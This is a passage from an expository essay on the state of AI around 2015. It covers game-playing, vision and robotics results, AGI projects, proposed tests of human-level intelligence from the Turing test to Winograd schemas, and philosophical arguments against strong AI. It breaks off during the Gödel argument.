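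However, DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each of the 49 games, and the Breakout network was useless at Boxing. Its weights linked pixel patterns in Breakout to points in that game, and did not represent anything the two games have in common. Training it further on Boxing would have overwritten much of what it had learned about Breakout. A person who learns a second game can still play the first, and usually learns the second faster.

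DQN's learning procedure was somewhat general, at least among games that give points often, but a player trained with it was a narrow system by any definition current in 2015.

A trained game-playing system could be narrow even within its own game. DeepMind's researchers tested DQN by starting it from positions that human players had reached. From these positions in the game Asterix, DQN scored 124.5, compared with 164.5 for random play and 7,536 for the human. Another DQN that started Asterix in the usual way scored 4,359, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN seems to have learned to handle the situations its own play produced, but little about the game more broadly.

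Part of the problem was the "max" in the formula. Every estimate contains some error, so the highest one tends to be too high by chance. Double DQN reduces this bias by using one set of weights to choose the next action and another to value it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports that Double DQN scored 5,285 in the same test at Asterix. The failure at Asterix was therefore a fault in one version of the method, and researchers fixed it within the year.

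### Recognising images and answering questions about them

The best-known vision test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program has up to five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belongs to, and makes an error if none is right. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported that six networks working together had an error rate of 4.94 per cent on 100,000 test images, compared with 6.66 per cent for the winner of the 2014 competition. The human error rate was 5.1 per cent, and the researchers believed their program was the first to beat it.

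That human figure came from one person, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on other ImageNet pictures and could see 13 example photographs of each category as he worked. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, much larger than the networks' lead of 0.16 points, so it would be safer to say that the networks had matched one well-prepared person.

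The networks and the person also made different mistakes. People have trouble telling apart ImageNet's 120 kinds of dog, and they sometimes forget that a category exists. The networks were good at fine distinctions but failed when recognising an object depended on context. They got 38 per cent of the spotlights wrong and 49 per cent of the letter openers. He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. By 2017, the last year of the ImageNet competition, the winning error rate had fallen to about 2.3 per cent.

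Answering questions about an image was a harder test than labelling it. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) asked people to write questions about photographs that any human could answer but a "smart robot" could not, such as how many bikes there are or whether a pizza is vegetarian. Ten other people answered each question. A program got full marks for an answer that at least three of them had given, and partial marks if only one or two had.

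| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who saw the picture | 83.3% |
| Best program | 58.2% |
| A program that never saw the picture | 48.8% |
| People who never saw the picture | 40.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 29.7% |

A program could get nearly half the marks without being given the pictures, because many answers could be guessed from the question alone. Bananas are usually yellow, and "2" is the right answer to about a quarter of the questions that ask for a number. The program had learned such patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples, which is probably why it did better than people who also answered without the pictures. The picture helped with questions such as which sport people are playing. But on questions beginning "how many", one program did slightly worse with the picture (40.3 per cent) than without it (43.8 per cent).

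Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their best program performed as well as a child aged 4.74 years. They based this estimate on online workers' opinions of how old a person would have to be to answer each question, so it is weak evidence of what children can do. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) raised the best score on the same test to 64.6 per cent, and by 2022 Google's PaLI model had scored about 84 per cent on a revised and harder version.

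### Go

Go was the hardest classic board game for computers because there are too many possible continuations to search and it is difficult to tell from a position who is winning. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on records of professional games. It predicted the expert's move in 55 per cent of positions, about as often as a strong amateur ranked 6 dan. Without looking ahead, it played about as well as a leading program that simulated two million positions per move.

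AlphaGo combined such networks with search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a "policy network" that selects promising moves and a "value network" that evaluates the resulting positions. With these networks, the program needs to examine only a small part of the possible continuations. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on 30 million moves by human experts and then on games against itself. It lost one of 500 games against other programs.

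In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion from 2013 to 2015, in London. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, though Fan won two of five informal games, in which the players had less time to think. Fan was a professional but well below the world's best. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016, so most people who wrote about AI in 2015 did not know of it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as the first time a champion of his calibre had lost a match to a computer.

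### Robots

Machines that had to act in the physical world were much less capable. In June 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots, with 23 teams taking part. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Three robots completed all eight. The fastest, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean institute KAIST, took just under 45 minutes.

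Human operators directed the robots from a distance and made most of the decisions, although DARPA deliberately interrupted the radio link, so the robots had to carry out some movements by themselves. The teams also knew seven of the eight tasks in advance. Even so, many robots fell over, some while trying to open the door. There was no formal human baseline, but a healthy adult could have finished the course in a few minutes. In April 2025 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2 hours 40 minutes, with human helpers alongside.

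### Projects that aimed at general intelligence

Of the teams behind these results, only DeepMind had set out to build a general machine. The AGI researchers shared that goal, and Goertzel sorted their designs into four groups in his 2014 survey. Symbolic designs work with explicit statements and rules. In emergentist designs, intelligence is supposed to arise from many simple units. Hybrid designs combine these two approaches, and universalist designs start from a mathematical ideal.

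Soar was the oldest of the best-known projects. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s as a symbolic "cognitive architecture", a fixed framework for all of an agent's thinking. Soar compares if-then rules with a description of the current situation and uses the rules that match to choose what to do. If they don't determine a choice, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and stores the solution as a new rule for later use. In 1997 a version of Soar flew hundreds of simulated missions in a US military exercise. The missions showed that the framework could support complicated behaviour in real time, but people had written the several thousand rules about air combat that it used. Arakawa and colleagues thought that acquiring knowledge was an unsolved problem for the whole symbolic approach. They also mentioned the frame problem, which is the difficulty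 of finding the few facts that matter to a decision without spending an impractical amount of time on all the others.

Pei Wang designed NARS, his reasoning system, to avoid that difficulty by never attempting a complete search. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If it has observed four ravens and three were black, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 3/4 and a confidence of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. After 400 ravens, 300 of them black, the frequency is the same but the confidence is 0.998, and a few more ravens of another color will hardly change the belief. NARS spends most of its time on high-priority beliefs and questions and gradually forgets the rest. By 2015 Wang and his collaborators had shown it drawing and revising conclusions in small problems, which they usually wrote in its formal language. This is some evidence that the logic works, but much weaker evidence that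 it would work with millions of beliefs that a machine had gathered for itself.

Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, was a hybrid. It kept facts, goals and procedures in one large network that several programs worked on at once. One reasoned about probabilities, another evolved small programs by trial and selection, and a third selected what to focus on. Goertzel expected each to help when another got stuck, and called this "cognitive synergy". The team planned to follow the stages of a child's development, beginning with the abilities of a preschooler. They had demonstrated virtual animals that learned tricks by imitation, and characters that planned simple actions in a world made of blocks. The synergy remained a hypothesis, because these demonstrations were simple enough that a more specialised program could have done the same.

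The universalists tried to approximate AIXI, the ideal agent behind the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, which no real computer can do. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a version that considers only a limited family of predictors, each of which guesses the next bit of input from the last few. It also samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all. Without being given the rules, the same program learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and, less well, a small version of Pac-Man. This showed real generality, but only on tiny problems. Arakawa and colleagues called the AIXI theory itself impractical, but noted that AGI researchers kept discussing it as the upper limit of general intelligence.

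DQN was therefore a more convincing demonstration of general learning than anything these four projects had produced. Their community was already paying attention to deep learning. AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013) for its August 2014 meeting lists a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, and a talk on adding learned word representations to Sigma, Rosenbloom's newer architecture. Soar, NARS and OpenCog all continued after 2015, but the general-purpose systems of the 2020s developed from deep learning.

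### How much data the networks needed

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake thought results like DQN's gave a misleading picture of how close machines were to human learning. In December 2015 he, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published an experiment in *Science* that used handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. People and programs saw one example of a character and had to find the same character among 20 others. People chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time and a standard deep network 13.5 per cent. The researchers' own program, which treated each character as a series of pen strokes, chose wrongly 3.3 per cent of the time. It had learned from other alphabets how strokes usually combine, so it needed only one example of a new character.

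One of the examples Lake and colleagues used in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN had the equivalent of about 924 hours of play at each game, while the human tester had two, yet DQN played Frostbite very poorly. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of 66.4 for random play, 157.4 for DQN and 4,202.8 for the human, which puts DQN about 2 per cent of the way from random play to the human level.

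They also pointed out that a person who has learned Frostbite can immediately play it with a different aim, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or helping a friend to learn. DQN could not, because its formula predicts only the ordinary score, without a separate account of what the floes and the igloo do. If the aim changes, the estimates are wrong and training has to begin again. Lake and colleagues thought that people do better because they use models of how things work, including an understanding of physical objects and other people's goals that develops early in life, and because they build new ideas out of old ones.

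Deep learning researchers could reply that the comparison was unfair because the human tester had played for two hours but had spent many years seeing objects fall, collide and get in the way. Kumaran and Hassabis had made much the same point about Breakout before the criticism appeared. That experience explains the gap but doesn't answer the criticism, since Lake and colleagues were arguing that a machine needs such knowledge before it starts playing.

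In a response published in 2017, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed with much of this diagnosis, but they wanted machines to learn their own models of the world. They worried that knowledge built in by designers would suit only the tasks the designers had thought of. Lake and colleagues were more willing to build in some knowledge.

In vision, networks transferred more of what they had learned to new tasks than critics claimed. Agrawal and colleagues took a network that others had trained to label ImageNet photographs and, without changing its weights, used its output to help answer questions it had not seen in training. This transfer was useful, although it did not help the program count. Large language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so there is some support for both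 sides.

### What a demonstration can establish

A successful demonstration shows that a system can do a task under the test conditions. A failure is less conclusive, because the system may need only a small change to its method, as DQN did at Asterix. A list of failures would therefore be weak evidence that no machine in 2015 had general intelligence.

The designs of the systems are better evidence. The best program in Agrawal and colleagues' test had to choose from 1,000 stock answers, so it could not have explained an answer however well it understood the picture. AlphaGo could only output moves in Go, so it could not have answered a question about chemistry. This argument doesn't work for Soar or OpenCog, because their designs put no such limit on what they might learn. For these two, the evidence has to come from demonstrations. Their makers had every reason to show the most general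 behaviour they could, and they showed the systems working on small problems and in simulated worlds.

A laboratory could also have kept a result secret, as DeepMind did with its match against Fan Hui. But DeepMind disclosed that match after about three months, and the program that played it was another specialized system.

Demonstrations are a poor guide to how soon machines will have general intelligence. In December 2014 a neural network played Go about as well as existing programs, and fifteen months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Over most of the same period, DeepMind's researchers improved their Atari-playing programs several times, but most of these programs scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge from the usual starting position. A forecaster judging by Go would have expected general intelligence much sooner than one judging by Montezuma's Revenge, and neither game showed how many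 other problems remained.

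## Tests proposed for human-level intelligence

Researchers can tell from a Go program's design that it is not generally intelligent, but they could not use this method to confirm that another machine was, so they wanted a test. The best-known one, the Turing test, was 65 years old in 2015, and many researchers no longer trusted it. That January, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others held a workshop called "Beyond the Turing Test", and several groups were already working on replacements. Machines have since passed some of these tests, but what passing shows is still disputed.

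### The Turing test and Eugene Goostman

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, each trying to convince her that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Typing hides the machine's body and voice. The interrogator may ask about anything, including poetry, chess and arithmetic, so Turing thought the game would test a very wide range of abilities. He thought passing was enough to show intelligence, but that a machine could fail and still be intelligent.

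Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Contest organisers later made fooling 30 per cent of judges the pass mark, though Turing did not say that a machine that did this would be a thinking machine.

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, 30 judges each held five pairs of five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. In each pair, the judge talked to a person and to one of five computer programs. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled ten of the 30 judges. The organisers declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed Turing's test for the first time.

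Most researchers who commented disagreed. One reason was that the pass mark was low. Judges guessing at random would have chosen the program half the time, so judges who chose it a third of the time could often tell the difference. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* explained that Turing's original proposal set a higher standard, requiring the machine to cause as many wrong guesses as a human player did. The sample was also small. With 30 judges, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, and the program would have failed if it had fooled nine judges instead of ten. According to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, the program had already convinced 25 per cent of judges in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012, so the milestone was a small improvement on an earlier result.

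Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the other main complaint, that the character excused the program's mistakes. A boy writing in a foreign language can misunderstand a question or know nothing about a subject without arousing suspicion. Vladimir Veselov, who led the programmers, said they had chosen the age partly for this reason.

In Communications of the ACM, the science writer Bennie Mols, one of the judges, described a typical conversation. When he asked about the situation in Ukraine, a chatbot replied that it would have to work on that and get back to him the next day. It later mentioned its "makers". Mols thought that chatbot programmers were fooling people with simple tricks, whereas Turing had hoped for a machine that could learn as a child does. Mols (2014) noted in *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing Test* that even Ray Kurzweil,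 who expected human-level machines sooner than most people did, was critical of the result.

### The experiments of 2025

Much stronger evidence that a machine could pass the Turing test came eleven years later. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and, through a research website, 158 paid volunteers. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, an interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Some of the language models received only brief instructions to appear human. Others were told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s program that responds to words such as "father" with stock questions about them.

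| Machine | Students chose it as the human | Paid volunteers chose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, brief instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The interrogators' success against ELIZA shows that they were not just guessing, which would have put every figure close to 50 per cent. They chose GPT-4.5, playing its character, as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person, so it passed on any ordinary reading of Turing's rules. Eugene Goostman's 33 per cent also looks unimpressive next to the figure for ELIZA, although the two sets of judges may have differed in other ways.

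Passing the test did not show that GPT-4.5 had general intelligence. The same model scored 36 per cent with brief instructions and 73 per cent with the character. The character's instructions, which told it not to claim wide knowledge of the world, could not have made it more intelligent. Like Eugene's programmers, Jones and Bergen found that posing as a young person with limited knowledge helped a program pass for human. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They cited a witness's style of writing more often than any other reason for their verdicts, in 27 per cent of games. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they chose a witness for not knowing something that they expected any AI to know, but they gave that reason much less often.

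Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. This is a fair point about GPT-4.5's conversation, which held up in direct comparison with a person's. But they also conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine is, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. They suggest longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might change the result.

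### Could a table of stored answers pass?

According to a philosophical objection that predates all these contests, a machine might fool every judge and still have no intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block began by improving the test. Human judges can be gullible, and they can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is strange, so he dropped the judge and considered the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it.

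Block then imagined a machine that has this capacity but is obviously not intelligent. Its programmers write down every conversation that could take place in an hour and keep all those in which one speaker's replies are sensible. Each time somebody types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and copies out the next line. The machine only looks up replies that its programmers judged sensible. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. But he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours.

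The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that nobody could build such a machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumed that people speak about 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations lasting t seconds is then roughly

$$N(t) = 2^{16.7t}$$

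Each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. After ten seconds there are about 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Shieber calculated that a machine as large as the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), would run out of space after 37 seconds. Such a machine would also be too slow, because answers could cross it no faster than light. Allowing for this lowered the limit to 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius would last for 5.6 seconds.

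This does not refute Block if we take the test as a definition of intelligence. A definition is supposed to cover every conceivable case, so one counterexample is enough, even if nobody could ever build it. (*Behaviorism and psychologism* answers Block differently, arguing that the fault in his machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.) But most people who use the test want evidence about real machines, and for them Shieber's reply is a good one. A typical game in Jones and Bergen's experiment had eight messages. Even if each message were only five words long, there would be about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible conversations at Shieber's rate, which is too many for GPT-4.5 to have passed by looking them up.

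A program without a complete table of replies could still pass the Turing test in many ways that do not require much intelligence. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), insisted that the imaginary program must really contain a reply to everything and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. The chatbot Eugene Goostman did rely on tricks, and it needed far less storage than Block's machine because it only had to get through five minutes with people who were mostly friendly. Searle's Chinese room raises the further question of whether any program that answers well thereby understands what it is saying.

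### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that did not reward deception and that anybody could mark. His Winograd Schema Challenge, which he proposed in 2011, uses pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The most famous pair is about packing:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

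The machine has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the sentence ending in "large" and the suitcase in the one ending in "small". The grammar is identical, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. Neither "large" nor "small" is associated much more strongly with trophies than with suitcases. People seem to work out the answer from knowing that a thing won't fit if it is too big or if its container is too small. Levesque and his colleagues thought a machine would need the same knowledge.

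The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to exclude sentences that a machine could solve by simpler means. It excluded a pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. It also excluded a pair about a racecar passing a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. These exclusions made good pairs hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the pairs, could produce about three an hour.

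The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in July 2016 at an international AI conference. Good Winograd schemas were scarce, so the organisers planned a preliminary round of 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly taken from books and other published writing. Programs needed at least 90 per cent to win the $25,000 prize. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that six programs from four teams entered and scored between 32 and 48 per cent. After the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files, the best score rose to 58 per cent. No program qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 volunteers tested on the material gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time.

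Just over three years later, the problem was largely solved. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues used a language model to reach 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. In November Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent. Language models had evidently learned enough from enormous amounts of text about how sentences continue that they could usually choose the right noun.

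Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the test's designers, concluded that it had never been "an adequate test of commonsense reasoning abilities". The designers had assumed that a machine would have to solve the sentences as people do. Some sentences were also easier than intended. In one, a storm brings a tree down on a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Roofs need repairing more often than trees do, so a machine can find the answer by word association. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences had this weakness. Some of the sentences, or very similar ones, may also have been in the models' training data. When researchers tried to correct for such problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

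The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in February 2011, when he wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for the sentences without solving the problem of understanding. Others had suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Later language models can explain why the trophy doesn't fit, which makes it harder to dismiss their answers as word association. But this doesn't settle whether they understand the sentences, because a model can also learn what good explanations look like.

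### An eighth-grade science exam

While the Winograd organisers were preparing their contest, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle tried school exams. Its researchers liked that exam questions come at many levels of difficulty, that a percentage score shows progress where the Turing test gives only a pass or fail, and that everyone knows roughly what an eighth-grader, aged about 13 or 14, can do. From October 2015 to February 2016 the institute ran a public contest with multiple-choice science questions. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) report in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program.

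Some questions asked for a fact, such as the number of chromosomes in a human body cell. Others took more thought. One asked how city administrators could encourage people to save energy, and the choices were lower parking fees, larger car parks, cheaper petrol, and lower bus and subway fares. To answer it, a pupil has to realise that lower fares would persuade some drivers to leave their cars at home, which would save fuel.

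Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 per cent. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31 per cent. His program searched textbooks, study guides and Wikipedia for text that matched the question and each possible answer, and he estimated that this alone could score up to 55 per cent. The rest came from clues such as the length of the answers. The program therefore answered many questions without the kind of reasoning pupils would use. All three prize-winners thought that scoring 80 per cent or more would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

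*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reported that the institute's own system, Aristo, scored over 90 per cent on eighth-grade questions and over 83 per cent on twelfth-grade ones. The questions came from New York State's exams, not from the contest, and the researchers left out those that had diagrams or needed a written answer. Much of Aristo's improvement came from language models. The scores don't show whether these models had begun to do some of the reasoning that the prize-winners had in mind, or whether a score above 80 per cent took less of that reasoning than they thought.

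Davis had objected to the whole approach before the contest began. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he pointed out that exams leave out whatever is obvious to people. No examiner asks whether a pencil is still in a pupil's bag after she carries the bag into another room. We can assume that a child who passes knows the answer, but not that a machine does. The same score is therefore better evidence of general ability in a child than in a machine.

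### A verbal IQ test

A test for very young children comes closer to testing the obvious things Davis had in mind. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, gave one to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that volunteers supplied over the web. A typical entry links two concepts by a relation, as in "a fawn is a deer". The researchers wrote short programs to turn the test questions into database searches, and a psychologist among them scored the answers. The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up the examples below.

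| Part of the test | Example | ConceptNet's score (average four-year-old = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

An IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, so the researchers had to choose an age for ConceptNet, which is a database. When they treated it as a four-year-old, its verbal IQ was 100, which is average. The score fell to 88 for a five-year-old and 72 for a seven-year-old. It also depended on which three parts of the test they counted, and could put ConceptNet anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds.

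ConceptNet made mistakes unlike a child's. Asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, it produced an answer about boxes. Given the clues that an animal lives in Africa, is a big yellowish-brown cat and has a mane if it is male, its top two answers were "dog" and "farm". A four-year-old with an average score would know that a farm is not an animal. Ohlsson and colleagues said that ConceptNet did not have the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, and offered the test only as a way to compare systems and find their weaknesses.

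This test never had a pass mark for machines. The language models of the 2020s can answer the published examples in ordinary English, without special programs to translate them, but this doesn't establish how they would score on the secret questions.

### Making coffee and earning a degree

AGI researchers also proposed tests that no system in 2015 could attempt. The coffee test began with a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, search the cupboards for coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Most adults could do this, but in 2015 the best disaster-response robots were falling over in front of doors, even with human operators directing them.

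Goertzel proposed the robot student test, in which a robot must enrol at a university, attend the same classes as human students and earn a degree. It would have to learn many subjects over several years, from lectures, books, laboratory work and other students. Its designers could not prepare it for every assignment.

No robot is generally credited with passing either test. In 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot working a coffee machine, but it had learned to use that machine beforehand, and the coffee test requires an unfamiliar house. Language models have passed many university-level exams, but they did not have to attend the classes or do the laboratory work that are also part of a degree.

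Goertzel concluded in 2014 that partial progress is harder to test for than full human-level ability. His idea of cognitive synergy suggests one reason. If general intelligence depends on several processes helping each other, a system with most of them might score little better than one with few, so its scores would not show how close it was. A simpler reason is that a partial test has to use a limited kind of problem, and engineers can usually find a special way to solve it. The Winograd schemas and the science exam both had this weakness. The makers of the later ARC benchmarks tried to avoid it by using puzzles that nobody could prepare for individually. Nilsson's employment test would make such shortcuts less useful by covering many jobs.

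Goertzel seems to have been right about measuring partial progress but too optimistic about testing for full human-level ability, which he thought was straightforward and could be done with, for example, the Turing test. A machine has now passed the usual five-minute version, and researchers still disagree about what this shows. A robot's graduation from college would be much more convincing, because imitating a person for five minutes takes less ability than passing a course in organic chemistry.

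The passes are better evidence of generality together than separately. In 2016 each test needed its own program, and Linhart's program could not have held a conversation or worked out what "it" meant in a sentence about a suitcase. By 2025 a single language model could chat, resolve pronouns and answer school science questions without being reprogrammed for each task, which was the requirement Watson had failed.

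## Arguments that strong AI is impossible, and the replies

People who thought strong AI was impossible, including some of the experts who answered "never" in surveys, could draw on several well-known arguments, most of them decades old by 2015. If sound, some of these arguments would show that a computer cannot understand or experience anything, and others that it cannot do everything a person can.

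### The Chinese room

John Searle wanted to refute the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind, so he asked what it would be like to be the computer. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument runs:

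1. A person could run any program for understanding Chinese, and give all the right answers, without understanding Chinese.
2. A computer running that program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle later gave a more abstract version of the argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as his "derivation from axioms". Its premises are that programs consist of rules about the form of symbols, that minds have thoughts with meaning, and that form is not enough for meaning. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise.

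The most common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese. Some defenders say that he would contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle answered that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

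Memorising the rules does not resolve the dispute. Suppose a man memorises a chess program as a long list of operations on ones and zeros, without knowing that the digits stand for chess pieces. He would play excellent chess while believing that he was doing arithmetic. What he knows is therefore a poor guide to what the process in his head is doing. Searle could reply that playing chess is only behaviour and understanding is something more. But then the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show, without further argument, that nothing in the system understands it. Searle's opponents could therefore accuse him of assuming what he had to prove, as he accused them.

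Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that Searle relied too much on what seems obvious. In 1990 they described a man waving a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark because he waves it far too slowly to produce visible light. Someone who concluded from the darkness that light cannot be electromagnetic waves would be wrong. Our intuition about a man slowly shuffling symbols might mislead us in the same way.

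Supporters of the robot reply argue that a computer with a camera and limbs would have some connection between its symbols and the things they stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He also pointed out that its supporters concede that handling symbols is not enough by itself for understanding. That is a good point against strong AI in Searle's sense, though not against someone who merely thinks that a robot could understand.

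In the brain-simulator reply, the program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she answers questions. If this machine doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle answered by imagining a man who operates a set of water pipes with a connection for every synapse, the junction between two neurons. The man turns the right taps to produce the right answers, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

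He never explained what this power consists of. He said scientists would have to investigate which materials have it, just as they have to investigate whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. This position is consistent, but it neither explains why neurons have the power and pipes do not, nor gives us a way to check whether a particular machine has it.

Searle's argument would rule out only a machine that understands solely because of its program. It would not rule out a capable machine, or even every conscious one, since Searle accepts that the room's answers are perfect and that an artificial nervous system could think. Whether a machine that understands because of its program could be conscious is a separate question. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that critics of Searle might hold that a program could create understanding without consciousness,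 or that a robot could be conscious without understanding language.

Searle continued to defend his Chinese room argument. In an October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*, he argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so we need not fear that they will decide to harm us. He gave a similar talk at Google in late 2015. His conclusion about harm does not follow from the Chinese room argument, because a chess computer can beat people even though, on Searle's account, it has no desire to win.

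### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians can do something no computer can. The Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued the same in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. A program that prints out mathematical theorems one after another is a formal system in another form. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F did prove G, it could also check the proof and so prove that G is false, and F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. But that is exactly what G asserts, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose drew a conclusion about minds:

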